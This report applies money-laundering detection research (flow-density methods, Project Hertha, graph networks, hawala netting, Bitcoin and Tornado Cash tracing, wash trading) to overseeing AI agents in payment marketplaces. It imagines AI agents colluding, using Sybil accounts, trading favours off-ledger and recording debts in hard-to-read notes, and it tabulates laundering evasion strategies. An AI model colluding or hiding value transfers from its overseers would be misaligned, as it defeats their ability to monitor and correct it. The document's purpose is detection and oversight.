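FlowScope adds up all the transfers in the period it covers, regardless of their order. *CubeFlow* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) also accounts for timing, because launderers tend to move money out of a middle account soon after it comes in. It divides the period into short intervals, 20 minutes long for the unnamed bank's data, and compares inflow with outflow in each. An account contributes f − 0.8q per interval, which sets the same 80% threshold as FlowScope with λ = 4. FlowScope would treat 100 units that enter and leave an account within one interval the same as 100 units that enter on Monday and leave on Friday. In CubeFlow, the account contributes 20 in the first case and −80 in each of two intervals in the second.

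On the Czech records, CubeFlow's average F-measure was between 0.94 and 0.97, and no competing method exceeded 0.73. FlowScope was not included in the comparison, so the tests don't show how much the added time information helped. Sun and colleagues also placed all of a middle account's invented transfers in a single interval, which suited their method. A launderer can respond by waiting longer before moving the money on, but the bank may freeze the account in the meantime. A software agent has no living expenses, so it can wait more easily than a mule who wants the cash, although this too is an inference.

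FlowScope is also limited to searching for one chain length at a time. Suppose a bank investigates any flow above 100 units. A criminal sends 60 units through one layer of middle accounts and 50 through two, all to the same destination. The whole flow is 110 units, but a search for one layer finds only 60 and a search for two finds only 50.

Tariq and Hassani (2023), in *Topology-Agnostic Detection of Temporal Money Laundering Flows in Billion-Scale Transactions*, found flows of this kind in about 1.1 billion transactions from five Dutch banks. Their method sets no chain length. It links two transactions if the account that received the first made the second soon afterwards. It then discards links between payments that seldom follow each other, which cut the number of links from 25 billion to 2.3 billion, and sorts the remaining transactions into closely linked groups. They did not run FlowScope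 on the data, but they describe two real flows that it would split by chain length, assuming it found each part. In one, both parts would fall below the threshold for suspicion. In the other, one of three parts would, so two suspicious accounts would be missed.

The problem of extra middle accounts has a more direct solution, which is to leave them out of the count. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Densest Flow Queries in Transaction Flow Networks (Complete Version)*, define the density of a flow as

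**density = maximum flow from sources to destinations / (number of sources + number of destinations)**

The maximum flow is the most money that can have travelled from the sources to the destinations, given the recorded transfers and their order in time. An account that sent 100 units on Monday and received 100 on Tuesday carries no flow, because it can't have passed on money it didn't yet have. With one source and one destination, 1,000 units have a density of 500 whether they go through 10 middle accounts or 100. To lower the density, a launderer needs more accounts at the ends of the chain, and ten sources and ten destinations bring it down to 50. A launderer with cheap accounts can therefore still reduce the density, but has to split up the money at its origin and leave it scattered at the end.

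An investigator gives the program lists of suspected sources and destinations and a minimum group size, and it searches for the densest flow between them. An exact search quickly becomes impractical, so Jiang and colleagues remove accounts step by step, much as FlowScope does, and prove that the result has at least a third of the highest possible density.

The researchers tested the method with Grab, a digital payments company in Southeast Asia, on a network of 3.38 million users, merchants, wallets and cards. In samples of known groups, fraudulent ones tended to have denser flows than honest ones of the same size, which supports the assumption that criminals concentrate their money. In a search for credit-card fraud, an existing program produced a list of suspects of whom 64.9% were guilty. The densest-flow search narrowed the list and raised that share to 95.8%. But it could drop up to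 four-fifths of the suspects, some of whom may be guilty. The paper gives conflicting accounts of how much of the improvement came from taking time order into account.

### Honest accounts that look the same

All these methods detect a flow pattern that honest businesses also produce. A payment processor collects money from thousands of shoppers and passes nearly all of it to merchants within days. Payroll firms and currency exchanges also forward almost everything they receive. These businesses handle far more money than most criminals do.

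Researchers usually set the largest of these aside. Before their 2023 analysis, Tariq and Hassani removed only the most connected one in a million accounts, but this also removed more than half of all transactions. Climaco recorded payments to and from busy addresses and known exchanges but did not follow the money beyond them. Setting these accounts aside makes the analysis manageable and avoids many false alarms, but an investigator loses track of any money that goes through a big processor.

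AI agents can also move money legitimately in a pattern that looks like laundering. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a job among other agents and gives each of them part of its budget. Suppose an orchestrator has $1,000 and gives $100 to each of ten sub-agents, and each of them spends $98 with the same data supplier. With λ = 1, every sub-agent contributes 96, and the twelve accounts score 960/12 = 80, close to the 83 for the laundering scheme with ten middle accounts. FlowScope can't distinguish the two cases, because in both of them one party moves money through accounts it controls, even though the orchestrator isn't trying to hide it.

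Good security practice could make such false alarms more common. It is safer to give each sub-agent only the money its task requires, just before it needs it. A sub-agent funded this way spends nearly everything it receives almost at once, so it resembles a middle account, and CubeFlow's use of time intervals would not prevent the false alarm. Sub-agents with generous budgets will score poorly as middle accounts, because much of their money will sit unspent or go back to the orchestrator.

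Even a fairly accurate test could then produce mostly false alarms. In a marketplace with 1,000 honest orchestrators and 10 laundering rings, for example, a test that flags 90% of the rings and 10% of the orchestrators would flag 9 rings and 100 orchestrators, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

Delivery receipts like those Gong proposes would help an overseer tell the two apart. A marketplace could also require orchestrators to register their sub-agents, and check a flagged group against the register before opening an investigation. A Sybil owner could register too, but doing so would reveal to the marketplace that one party controls all the accounts.

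## Project Hertha and the value of seeing the whole payment network

FlowScope searches the records of one bank, but launderers often use several banks, each of which sees only part of the chain. The operator of a payment system, the network that carries transfers between banks, can see much more of the chain, although it knows less about each customer. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, worked with the Bank of England to measure how much this wider view helps. With the operator's help, banks found 12% more illicit accounts than they did alone, according to the Hub's report, *Project Hertha* (2025).

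### How the experiment worked

The project team knew of no suitable real payment dataset that covered many banks and identified the illicit accounts, so it made an artificial one. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's full report, *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*, the team trained AI models on anonymised bank records and used them to simulate a year of consumer payments in Britain. The simulation produced 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks.

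The team added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. In a fan-out scheme, for example, one account spreads money over many others, and in a fan-in scheme many accounts pay into one. Another type moves money in a circle. One type has no network pattern and consists of very large transactions and cash withdrawals. In total, 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit.

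Each bank could use everything it knew about its own customers, including their cash withdrawals. The operator had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment in its system, with codes in place of the sender's and receiver's names.

The team trained its detectors on labelled examples of seven types of scheme from the first nine months and tested them on the last three months. It withheld the labels for the other three types to imitate criminal methods that nobody has identified yet. Every detector had to flag 1% of accounts, the same share that was illicit, so its recall and precision were roughly equal. A detector that found 44% of the illicit accounts was right in about 44% of its flags.

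| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The operator did almost as well as the banks with far less information about each customer. Cooperation between the two raised the share of illicit accounts found by five percentage points overall and by eight for new types of scheme, but about half of the illicit accounts still went undetected.

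The gain also depended on how banks used the operator's risk scores for accounts. Banks that relied on these scores alone did worse than they did with their own detectors. They did best when they fed the scores into their own detectors, which could then use past cases to learn when the scores were useful.

### Where the wider view helps

Suppose a launderer with £9,000 at Bank 1 sends £900 to each of ten accounts at six other banks, and all ten forward the money to one account at Bank 8. Bank 1 sees ten payments leave. Each of the six banks in the middle sees one or two customers receive £900 and pay out £900, and Bank 8 sees ten payments arrive from ten strangers. Only the operator has a record of all twenty transfers, so only it can see that all the money went from one account to another.

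Suppose the ten people in the middle withdraw the £900 in cash instead, and someone carries it to Bank 8. The operator sees only the first ten transfers, but the banks still see the withdrawals and the deposit.

Hertha's results fit this pattern. Cooperation helped most with schemes in which many accounts at different banks paid one another through the same system, and it doubled detection accuracy for some of these. It helped little or not at all with schemes that used few accounts or mixed cash with other payment methods.

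Records of what AI agents do are also split among companies. A wallet provider sees payments, a marketplace sees bids and ratings, and a company that sells access to a model sees how much computing power each customer uses. By analogy with Hertha, these companies might find more collusion if they exchanged risk scores, which they could do without handing over their full records. The benefit would depend on how much of the collusion appears in those records, and agents that collude without paying each other leave no chain of payments to trace.

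### Learning from confirmed cases

Hertha's main detectors were *supervised*, meaning they learned from accounts already labelled as illicit or honest. The team also tested *unsupervised* detectors, which use no labels and look for unusual accounts. Using payment-system data, supervised detectors found 39% of illicit accounts and unsupervised detectors found 6%. For new types of scheme, they found 31% and 5%.

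Flagging 1% of accounts at random would find 1% of the illicit ones, so the unsupervised detectors did about six times better than chance. But between 92% and 95% of their flags were false. Many honest customers do unusual things, such as selling a house or emptying a savings account to pay for a wedding. FlowScope needs no labels either, but it looks for one specific pattern of laundering, so we can't infer from Hertha's result how well FlowScope would have done.

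This is a serious problem for overseers of AI agents, because there are few confirmed cases of agent collusion to learn from. The BIS Innovation Hub suggests that a payment system could get its first labels from sources such as artificial examples, banks' past reports and information from the police. It could also start with an unsupervised detector and collect cases by investigating what the detector flags. If 6% of an agent marketplace's flags were correct, 1,000 investigations would yield about 60 confirmed cases. Overseers could also stage collusion in experiments and train a detector on the results.

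The training cases may not have to match future ones exactly. Hertha's supervised detectors found 31% of the accounts in new types of scheme after training only on the old types. But the same team designed all ten types and simulated them in the same way, so new types of real crime may differ more from the old ones.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even with good labels, a detector can flag far more honest agents than colluders, as it did with honest orchestrators in the earlier marketplace example. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 agents are colluding, and a detector flags 90% of the colluders and 1% of the honest agents. It flags 90 colluders and 999 honest agents, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. An operator who suspended every flagged agent would suspend about eleven honest agents for each colluder.

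The general formula is

**precision = rb / [rb + a(1 − b)]**

where r is recall, a is the false-alarm rate and b is the *base rate*, the share of all agents that are colluding. Raising recall to 100% in this example would lift precision only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the detector flagged 0.09% of honest agents instead of 1%, half of its flags would be correct.

An operator can also apply a second test to the flagged agents. If that test is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, it will again flag 81 of the 90 colluders and about 10 of the 999 honest agents, so 89% of the agents still flagged will be colluders. But errors are often related, and an honest orchestrator that fails one test of payment patterns will probably fail another. A check of delivery receipts would be a better second test because it uses different evidence.

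Another option is to flag fewer accounts. When Hertha's payment-system detector flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were false. Those 500 were 0.2% of the accounts scored, which implies about 2,500 illicit accounts in all, so the detector found roughly a fifth of them. With a looser threshold, it found 51% of the illicit accounts, but 73% of its flags were false.

### Graph neural networks

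Many researchers now try to detect laundering with *graph neural networks*. These learn from a *transaction graph*, a network whose points are accounts and whose arrows are the transfers between them. Each account starts with a list of numbers, such as its age and how many payments it has made. The network then updates every account's numbers in a series of layers. In a simple version, the update for account v is

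**new hᵥ = ψ(hᵥ, average of φ(hᵤ) over all neighbours u)**

where hᵥ is the account's current list of numbers, and φ and ψ are functions that the network learns from labelled examples. After three layers, an account's numbers reflect those of accounts up to three steps away. A final calculation turns them into a probability that the account is illicit.

An account's neighbours can help or mislead a detector. Suppose each account has one suspicion score, and a layer averages that score with the mean score of the account's neighbours. A mule whose own payments look ordinary might start at 0.2. If its neighbours have scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, its score rises to 0.5. But a launderer who starts at 0.9 and deals only with honest accounts at 0.1 also ends up at 0.5. Real neural networks learn subtler rules, but they can make the same kind of mistake.

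Graph networks have done well on bank data from India. In *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, Ahmad and Deodhar (2026) used five years of records released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub. Of the 94,063 usable labelled accounts, 2.6% belonged to confirmed mules. Their graph has points for customers, addresses and individual transactions as well as accounts, so two accounts registered at the same address are only two steps apart. For each mule, they used only records from before the bank flagged the account.

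In a test on 14,110 accounts kept out of training, the graph network found 337 of 373 mules and raised 68 false alarms, a precision of 83%. The best of three decision-tree methods found 222 mules with 58 false alarms. But the trees were at least as good for a team that can investigate only 100 accounts, since the first 100 alerts from one of them included 99 mules, against 92 for the graph network. The trees had no information about an account's neighbours, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the graph network's advantage came from its design and how much from the extra information.

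The 83% also depends on the base rate. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, only about 15% of flags would be correct if one agent in 1,000 were colluding. Ahmad and Deodhar also note that they had to treat every account without a confirmed offence as honest. If a ring of mules had escaped detection, the network would have learned to treat the ring's behaviour as normal. This could be a bigger problem with AI agents, since an overseer who has confirmed only a few cases may have missed many more.

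Results on Bitcoin are much less encouraging. Many researchers use a set of labelled transactions from Elliptic, a blockchain analysis company, on which graph networks had seemed to beat simpler methods. Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, repeated the comparison under stricter rules, training the networks on the first 34 of 49 time periods without access to later transactions. The best graph network had an F-measure of 0.69. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 0.82 without using the connections between transactions. In a separate test, a graph network improved from 0.29 to 0.38 when Maganti replaced the real connections with random ones. Maganti attributes this to fraudulent transactions in this dataset having mostly legitimate neighbours, as in the second half of the example above. Detection also nearly collapsed late in the test, when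 the share of fraudulent transactions fell from 11.6% to 0.3%.

The random forest's high score may be misleading too. Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, note that the Elliptic data describe transactions partly through totals for the addresses involved, and that these totals include later activity, which a detector in real use would not have. They recalculated the 55 measures in Elliptic++, a related dataset that labels addresses instead of transactions, using only what was known at the time of each prediction. The random forest's F-measure fell from 0.85 to 0.29, and it no longer did better than a simple statistical model. These tests don't show which method is best for Bitcoin, but they are a good reason to distrust high scores from any test that ignores the order of events.

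### The limits of synthetic data

Artificial data avoid some of these problems, because whoever creates the data knows which accounts are guilty. But they also have to decide how those accounts behave. Many generators insert laundering schemes from a fixed set of templates, and a detector can score well by learning to recognise those templates.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make the task harder in *TransXion*. They altered real illicit networks in varied ways and inserted them into about 3 million simulated transactions among 50,000 people and businesses. Five graph networks had F-measures between 0.42 and 0.49 on these data, compared with 0.91 to 0.98 on SAML-D, an older artificial dataset.

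Chen and colleagues chose alterations to make detection harder, which doesn't necessarily make their test more realistic. Their results do show that graph networks can be misled when launderers adapt. When the researchers altered the laundering schemes in another artificial dataset and left the honest payments unchanged, a graph network's F-measure fell from 0.64 to 0.50.

Hertha has similar limits, since its schemes came from experts' descriptions rather than bank records. The team compared the simulated payments with real payment statistics, but that can't show whether the simulated criminals behave realistically. The simulation also left out business accounts, so payroll firms and payment processors couldn't cause false alarms. AI agents that buy and sell all day resemble businesses more than consumers, so a marketplace should expect more false alarms than Hertha's figures suggest.

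### The privacy objection

Monitoring a whole payment network means analysing the payments of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything, which has drawn strong objections in the Netherlands. In 2020 a group of Dutch banks set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), which pooled their customers' payments above €100 and searched them for signs of laundering (Mondaq, *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*). The government proposed a bill that would have given TMNL a firmer legal basis, but the Dutch data protection authority warned that it would "open the door to unprecedented mass surveillance" (IAPP, *Dutch DPA says money laundering bill would cause 'unprecedented mass surveillance'*, 2022).

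The BIS Innovation Hub answers the privacy concern by noting that Hertha's payment-system detectors used codes instead of names and only a few facts about each payment. It adds that the detectors used data that payment systems already store, so little information would have to be moved.

The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had already rejected an argument like the first one. In its 2023 letter to the finance minister, *Nadere toelichting standpunten wetsvoorstel plan van aanpak witwassen*, it accepted that replacing names with codes greatly reduces the harm from a data leak, but argued that codes do not protect people from the consequences of the analysis. A bank can still match a flagged code to a customer, and the authority feared that some people might end up unable to open an account anywhere. It also considered the scale disproportionate, at about 10 billion transactions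 a year from 35 million customers, when only a small percentage were connected with laundering.

Hertha's second answer is stronger, because its design needs no new central store of payments like TMNL's. The design would still involve analysing everyone's payments, which was the authority's main objection. The project did not examine the legal questions, but its report says that any real system would need the consent of banks and ultimately of their customers.

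The Dutch banks decided to wind TMNL down in 2024 because they judged its model incompatible with a new European Union regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*). The regulation permits banks to pool transaction data only for customers who are, or may turn out to be, higher-risk (Loyens & Loeff, *The EU AML package and implications for the Dutch draft action plan*). It applies from July 2027 (DNB, the Dutch central bank, *European AML/CFT framework*).

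A marketplace that monitors AI agents working for private individuals faces much the same privacy objection, because an agent's payments can reveal what its principal buys, from whom and how often. This is far less of a concern for a company that monitors only its own agents, spending its own money.

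## Hawala, mixers and value that moves outside the traced ledger

The payment-system operator in Project Hertha had a record of every transfer between banks, but people can also move value without a transfer, as hawala brokers have done for centuries. Users of cryptocurrency mixers make transfers on public ledgers, but in a way that hides who paid whom.

### Hawala and netting

Hawala is a way of sending money that has long been common in South Asia, the Middle East and parts of Africa. A customer gives cash to a broker in one country, and a partner broker in another country pays the recipient from cash held there. The brokers record the debt and settle it later. Many customers are migrant workers who send small sums to relatives without bank accounts.

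Suppose a customer in New York sends $1,000 to Mumbai. The New York broker takes the cash, the Mumbai broker pays the recipient in rupees, and the New York broker now owes the Mumbai broker $1,000. A week later a customer in Mumbai sends $900 to New York, so the Mumbai broker owes the New York broker $900. The brokers cancel $900 of debt on each side and settle the remaining $100 by bank transfer.

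| | New York broker's cash | Mumbai broker's cash |
|---|---|---|
| First customer | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Second customer | −$900 | +$900 |
| Settlement | −$100 | +$100 |
| Total | $0 | $0 |

Both brokers' accounts balance. The customers have sent $1,900, but the only transfer between the two countries is for $100, which is a tenth of the larger debt and about 5% of the total. For two opposite debts a and b, the share that an investigator can see is

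**|a − b| / (a + b)**

and if the debts are equal, it is zero.

A larger network can cancel even more debts. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, gives an example in *The Role of Hawala and Other Similar Service Providers in ML/TF* (2013). An American broker owes an Indian broker, and a Somali broker owes the American. When a customer in India sends money to Somalia, the Somali broker pays the recipient, so the Indian broker now owes the Somali broker and all three debts cancel out. If each debt came from a $1,000 remittance, recipients have received $3,000 in total and no money has crossed a border.

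Banks use netting too, so it isn't in itself a sign of crime. Many hawala brokers also settle through banks. In Sweden, according to FATF, they typically add up their transactions each month or at another agreed time and wire the difference abroad as a lump sum. The bank records that payment but not the customers behind it.

The best evidence is in the brokers' books. FATF lists "paperless system" among the myths about hawala. Brokers work on small margins and need to track every payment, and those who serve criminals need good records to follow complicated settlements. An investigator who obtains both brokers' books can reconcile them and match each payer with a recipient. These books are hard to obtain. A slight majority of the countries that FATF surveyed prohibited such brokers, and in most of the others relatively few had registered.

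More than 80% of the jurisdictions in a survey by FATF (2026) named underground banking and hawala among the main channels for professional money laundering. *Underground banking becomes ‘money laundering as a service’*, Moonstone's account of the findings, describes one network that handled about €500 million of criminal money in eight months. Some brokers now settle in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies pegged to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. A public ledger may then record the settlement, but only the net amount. Some jurisdictions also reported AI tools that split up transactions and manage mule accounts. FATF cautions that too little is detected to estimate reliably how common any of this is.

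### Trade at the wrong price

Brokers can also settle a debt through trade. Instead of wiring $100 to Mumbai, the New York broker could arrange a shipment of goods worth $500 but invoiced at $400. The bank records an ordinary $400 purchase, and the buyer is $100 better off.

An investigator can compare the invoice with the market price. This works well for standard goods such as citric acid but badly for goods with no market price, such as custom datasets or one-off analyses, and AI agents are likely to sell many of those. If agent A pays agent B $120 for data worth $20, the ledger records a purchase, and only someone who can value the data will notice the $100 side payment. Applying this to AI agents is an inference from human trade.

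### Grouping addresses by owner

Bitcoin's public ledger records every transaction between addresses but contains no names, and one person can create any number of addresses. In *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013), Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues used two rules to work out which addresses belonged to the same user.

Their first rule, which earlier researchers had also used, is that if one transaction spends money from several addresses, the same party controls all of them. This is fairly safe because the sender needs the secret key to each address. If one transaction spends from addresses A and B, and another spends from B and C, then all three belong to the same party. The rule reduced about 12.1 million addresses to 5.6 million groups.

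The second rule identifies the address that receives the payer's change. A Bitcoin user can't spend only part of a sum they received, so someone who received 10 bitcoins and wants to pay 3 sends 3 to the seller and 7 back to themselves, often at a new address that the software creates automatically. If exactly one of the receiving addresses has never appeared before, the rule assigns it to the payer.

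Identifying change addresses is riskier. Under the first version of the rule, 13% of the supposed change addresses later received money again, which suggested a mistake. Most of these cases involved betting sites that paid winnings back to the address that had placed the bet. Allowing for that cut the apparent error rate to 1%, and waiting a week before assigning an address cut it to 0.17%. Even so, the remaining mistakes merged the exchange Mt. Gox, the drug market Silk Road and several other services into one group of 1.6 million addresses. A single wrong link joins two whole groups, so even a tiny error rate can merge many unrelated addresses. Meiklejohn and colleagues tightened the rule again and got about 3.4 million groups.

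To put names to the groups, the researchers made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services. This identified 1,070 addresses directly, and the grouping extended the names to more than 1.8 million. They then followed the money from seven thefts, and in six of them some of it had reached known exchanges. After the theft of 3,171 bitcoins from the gambling site Betcoin, they traced only 374 to exchanges. Tracing even a few coins to an exchange can be enough for an investigator, because the exchange may know the customer's name and can be ordered to reveal it.

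### What pooling does to the link

A mixer takes deposits from many customers and pays them out of a common pool, so outsiders can't tell whose money went where. This only works if the mixer has enough customers. When Meiklejohn and colleagues tried four early mixers, one stole their money and another twice sent back the same coins they had deposited, possibly because it had no other customers.

Tornado Cash, a later mixer, runs as a program on Ethereum and other blockchains, and no company holds the money. *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) explains how it works. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), along with a code calculated from a secret number. To withdraw to a new address, the user supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know the secret behind one of the deposits without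 revealing which one. Everyone in a pool deposits the same amount, so an investigator can't use the amounts to match withdrawals to deposits. If 100 deposits are waiting in the pool, an investigator with no other evidence has a 1% chance of matching a withdrawal correctly.

The pool's deposits minus its withdrawals still equal what is left in it, and anyone can check this, so there is no balance gap to find.

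Users often reveal which withdrawals are theirs, however. Cristodaro and colleagues looked for people who deposited and withdrew with the same address, or whose two addresses had dealt directly with each other. These rules linked between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals to deposits. A third rule matched each remaining deposit with the next withdrawal, assuming that many people withdraw quickly, and raised the share to as much as 34.7%. The researchers rightly call this rule speculative, since in a busy pool a withdrawal will follow any deposit, whether or not the same person made both. Together the three rules linked $2.3 billion of withdrawals, but the firmer figure is the more than $1.1 billion linked by address reuse on Ethereum alone.

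Attackers who launder money through mixers are more careful than the average user. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers*, collected 27 cases in which attackers had put about $1.1 billion into Tornado Cash or a similar service, Railgun. They tested three common linking rules, none of which flagged more than 1.5% of the laundering addresses. The most widely applicable rule worked in only 4 of the 27 cases. Railgun screens deposits against lists of known criminal addresses, but this did little better. Of the 37 laundering addresses that had used Railgun, 28 had no flagged deposits.

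Fu and colleagues therefore built a detector, MixGuard, which groups transactions that probably belong to the same case rather than trying to match deposits with withdrawals. To do this, it compares how addresses behave and where money travels before and after the mixer. The grouping is possible because a large theft requires many addresses, and they tend to have contacts in common. In an average case, 90% of the depositing addresses had received money from a sender that also funded another depositing address.

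On cases left out of its training, 95.8% of the transactions MixGuard flagged were laundering, and its top ten groups contained an average of 96% of each case's transactions. A standard classifier was almost as precise, at 95.7%, but its top ten groups contained only 28%. MixGuard's main advantage is therefore that it connects one party's scattered transactions, which an overseer looking for Sybil agents also needs to do. But all 27 cases came from public investigations, so the data exclude launderers who left too little evidence to investigate.

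### How much investigators find

Police sometimes seize an illegal service's records, which can then be used to test commercial tracing. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared the findings of Chainalysis, the largest tracing company, with records from a mixer and two illegal online markets. Chainalysis's coverage of these services ranged from 24.5% to 94.9%, and fewer than 0.5% of its attributions were false. When such a company links an address to a criminal service, it is very probably right, but when it finds no link, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

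*Mixed Signals*, by Miedema, Lubbertsen and colleagues, points out that a mixer run by a single operator can be a source of evidence because it collects personal information about its users. Researchers can also send money through a mixer and watch where it comes out. *Unmixing the mix* (2025) describes doing this with two Bitcoin mixers to learn their patterns. An investigator who does the same has to pay the mixer's fees, and the results may go out of date when the operator changes its methods.

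Mixing did not protect the launderers in the best-known court case. In 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein stole about 120,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he and his wife, Heather Morgan, used mixers, illegal online markets and several cryptocurrencies to hide the money, and bought gold coins that Morgan buried. In 2022 the authorities seized 94,000 of the bitcoins, about 78% of the total. BeInCrypto's *Bitfinex Hacker Sentenced Five Years for $10 Billion Bitcoin Heist* calls this the largest such recovery in American history.

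Roman Sterlingov, who operated one of those mixers, Bitcoin Fog, also went to prison. A court sentenced him to more than 12 years and ordered him to pay $395.6 million and give up about 1,345 bitcoins held in the mixer's wallet, the U.S. Department of Justice reported. An appeals court heard his challenge to the conviction in May 2026 (Dreid, *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial*). Such cases prove that tracing can succeed against determined launderers, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does, because launderers who aren't caught never appear in court.

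### Recruited accounts

Detectors such as FlowScope rely on one criminal's accounts behaving alike. In crowdsourced laundering, organisers recruit many ordinary people through messaging apps and pay them to pass money along. The recruits have real identities and pass an exchange's checks. Their habits differ, and several gangs may share the same recruits, so their accounts show no single pattern to look for.

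On the TRON blockchain, an account can lend another account network resources that reduce its transaction fees, and laundering groups often do this to save money. In *Detection of Crowdsourcing Cryptocurrency Laundering via Multi-Task Collaboration*, Li, Zhou and Sun (2025) used these loans, which are public and separate from the payments, to learn which accounts belonged together. Their detector outperformed existing methods by an average of 53.4% on crowdsourced laundering.

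Two AI agents that never pay each other might similarly reveal a connection by drawing on the same computing quota or having the same party pay their fees. An overseer can look for such links only if someone records them, as TRON does.

### The assumption behind each method

Each evasion strategy defeats a detection method by breaking an assumption that the method relies on. Investigators can counter all of these strategies, but doing so involves trade-offs.

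| Strategy | Assumption it breaks | Investigators' counter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting amounts | Suspicious transfers are large | Add up transfers across accounts and look for runs just below a limit | False alarms from payrolls and other honest payments |
| Layering | A short trace reaches the owner | Follow whole chains and score groups of accounts | Heavy computing, and confusion with honest middle accounts |
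| Pooling | Each payment has a visible payer and payee | Find reused addresses, seize records, group similar behaviour | Uncertain matches, and less privacy for honest users |
| Changing ledgers | One observer sees the whole route | Combine records and license exchanges | Slow cooperation, and providers that stay offshore |
| Netting | Value moves only when money does | Obtain and reconcile both brokers' books | Searches, licensing and supervision |
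| Mispriced trade and barter | All value appears as money at a fair price | Value the goods and check what each side delivered | Expert checks, and many goods with no market price |

Splitting money into smaller transfers can backfire because the regularity is a clue. Merkle Science's *The Ultimate Guide to Tracing Stolen Crypto in 2025* describes thieves who kept every withdrawal from an exchange below $7,000. The company, which sells tracing software, argues that an automated system would have flagged so many transfers under the same limit.

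Moving money between ledgers has become easier. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) describes the spread of services that let users swap one cryptocurrency for another without handing their money to an intermediary. Such a service may have no customer records to share. If a company runs the service, governments can require a licence, and Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that FATF has published good practices for detecting, licensing and penalising offshore providers. An AI agent with a corporate card, a marketplace wallet and a stablecoin account already uses three ledgers, so an overseer may have to trace money across ledgers even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

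Tougher enforcement can also hurt honest users. FATF warns that treating everyone who uses informal transfers as a suspect could push more of them into unregulated channels, where their payments would be harder to trace (Moonstone).

### What agents could exchange instead of money

Two colluders may not need money if each has something the other wants. There is good evidence that some human brokers settle in merchandise or precious metals, but similar settlement between AI agents is an inference. Agents could plausibly trade favours, data, computing work or the promise of future business.

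Suppose agent A chooses suppliers for its principal, and agent B writes product reviews. A gives B's principal a contract that brings in $20 of profit, although another bidder was better. Later B writes an undeserved review that brings A's principal $20 in extra sales. The payment ledger contains the customers' ordinary purchases but no payment between A and B. Computing records don't help much either, because each favour may take only a few cents' worth of processing. FlowScope's proven limit on undetected money doesn't apply, since it covers only transfers in the ledger.

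A can give B a copy of its data or access key and still have the original. When A does computing work for B, the work shows up only on A's meter. A promise of future business leaves no trace until the business arrives, and then it looks like any other sale.

Barter works only if each side wants what the other can offer or they can find a chain of further partners, as hawala brokers do. Someone also has to remember who owes what. Language-model agents often start a new session with no memory of earlier ones unless their software saves notes, so a long exchange of favours would probably require a record in those notes, in messages or in public ratings. An overseer who can read these might find the equivalent of a hawala broker's books. But the search would expose the principals' private business, and the agents might record their debts in a form that is hard to recognise. The search would also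 miss agents that can coordinate without any exchange, since they would have no debts to record.

An overseer could also keep a ledger of favours, recording which agents hire, approve and recommend one another, and look for pairs that help each other unusually often. Some pairs will do so by chance, and others because they are honest agents that work well together. If each of 300 agents gives a top rating to five others at random, we should expect about 13 pairs to give each other top ratings.

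The overseer could get stronger evidence by checking whether the favours were deserved. An independent reviewer could grade a random sample of the work that A approved. If 12 of 40 jobs by B fail the review, compared with 2 of 40 jobs by other agents, A has probably been favouring B, whether or not B paid for it. The favouritism could still be an honest bias in A's judgement, and the marketplace has to pay for the second review of each sampled job.

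## Wash trading on Polymarket

Agents that trade favours may leave almost nothing in a payment ledger, whereas wash traders want the ledger to show as much activity as possible. A *wash trade* is a trade between accounts acting together that inflates activity without changing anyone's real position. Some of the best evidence on detecting such trades comes from Polymarket, a prediction market that records every trade on a public blockchain but not who owns the accounts.

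A prediction market sells contracts on future events, which on Polymarket are Yes and No shares for each question. Once the outcome is clear, a winning share pays $1 and a losing share pays nothing, so a price of 30 cents for Yes implies a probability of about 30%. If one user offers 30 cents for a Yes share and another offers 70 cents for a No share, the exchange takes the dollar and creates one Yes share and one No share. Owners can also sell their shares before the event. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, counted 1.24 billion trades by more than 3 million accounts up to September 2026.

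### Why anyone would trade with themselves

Suppose a trader controls two accounts and buys 1,000 Yes shares with one and 1,000 No shares with the other. The two purchases cost $1,000 together and will pay back $1,000 whatever happens. The trader has taken no risk, but the market now looks busier. The trader can inflate activity further by selling the same shares from account to account.

*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the conditions that made wash trading on Polymarket attractive. Polymarket did not verify users' identities and, during the period studied, charged no trading fees. Many users expected it to issue its own cryptocurrency and give some to active traders, as other crypto companies had done, and in October 2025 Polymarket confirmed that it would. High volume also moves a market up the home page. The same incentive to fake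 activity exists wherever activity earns rewards, including on payment systems for AI agents.

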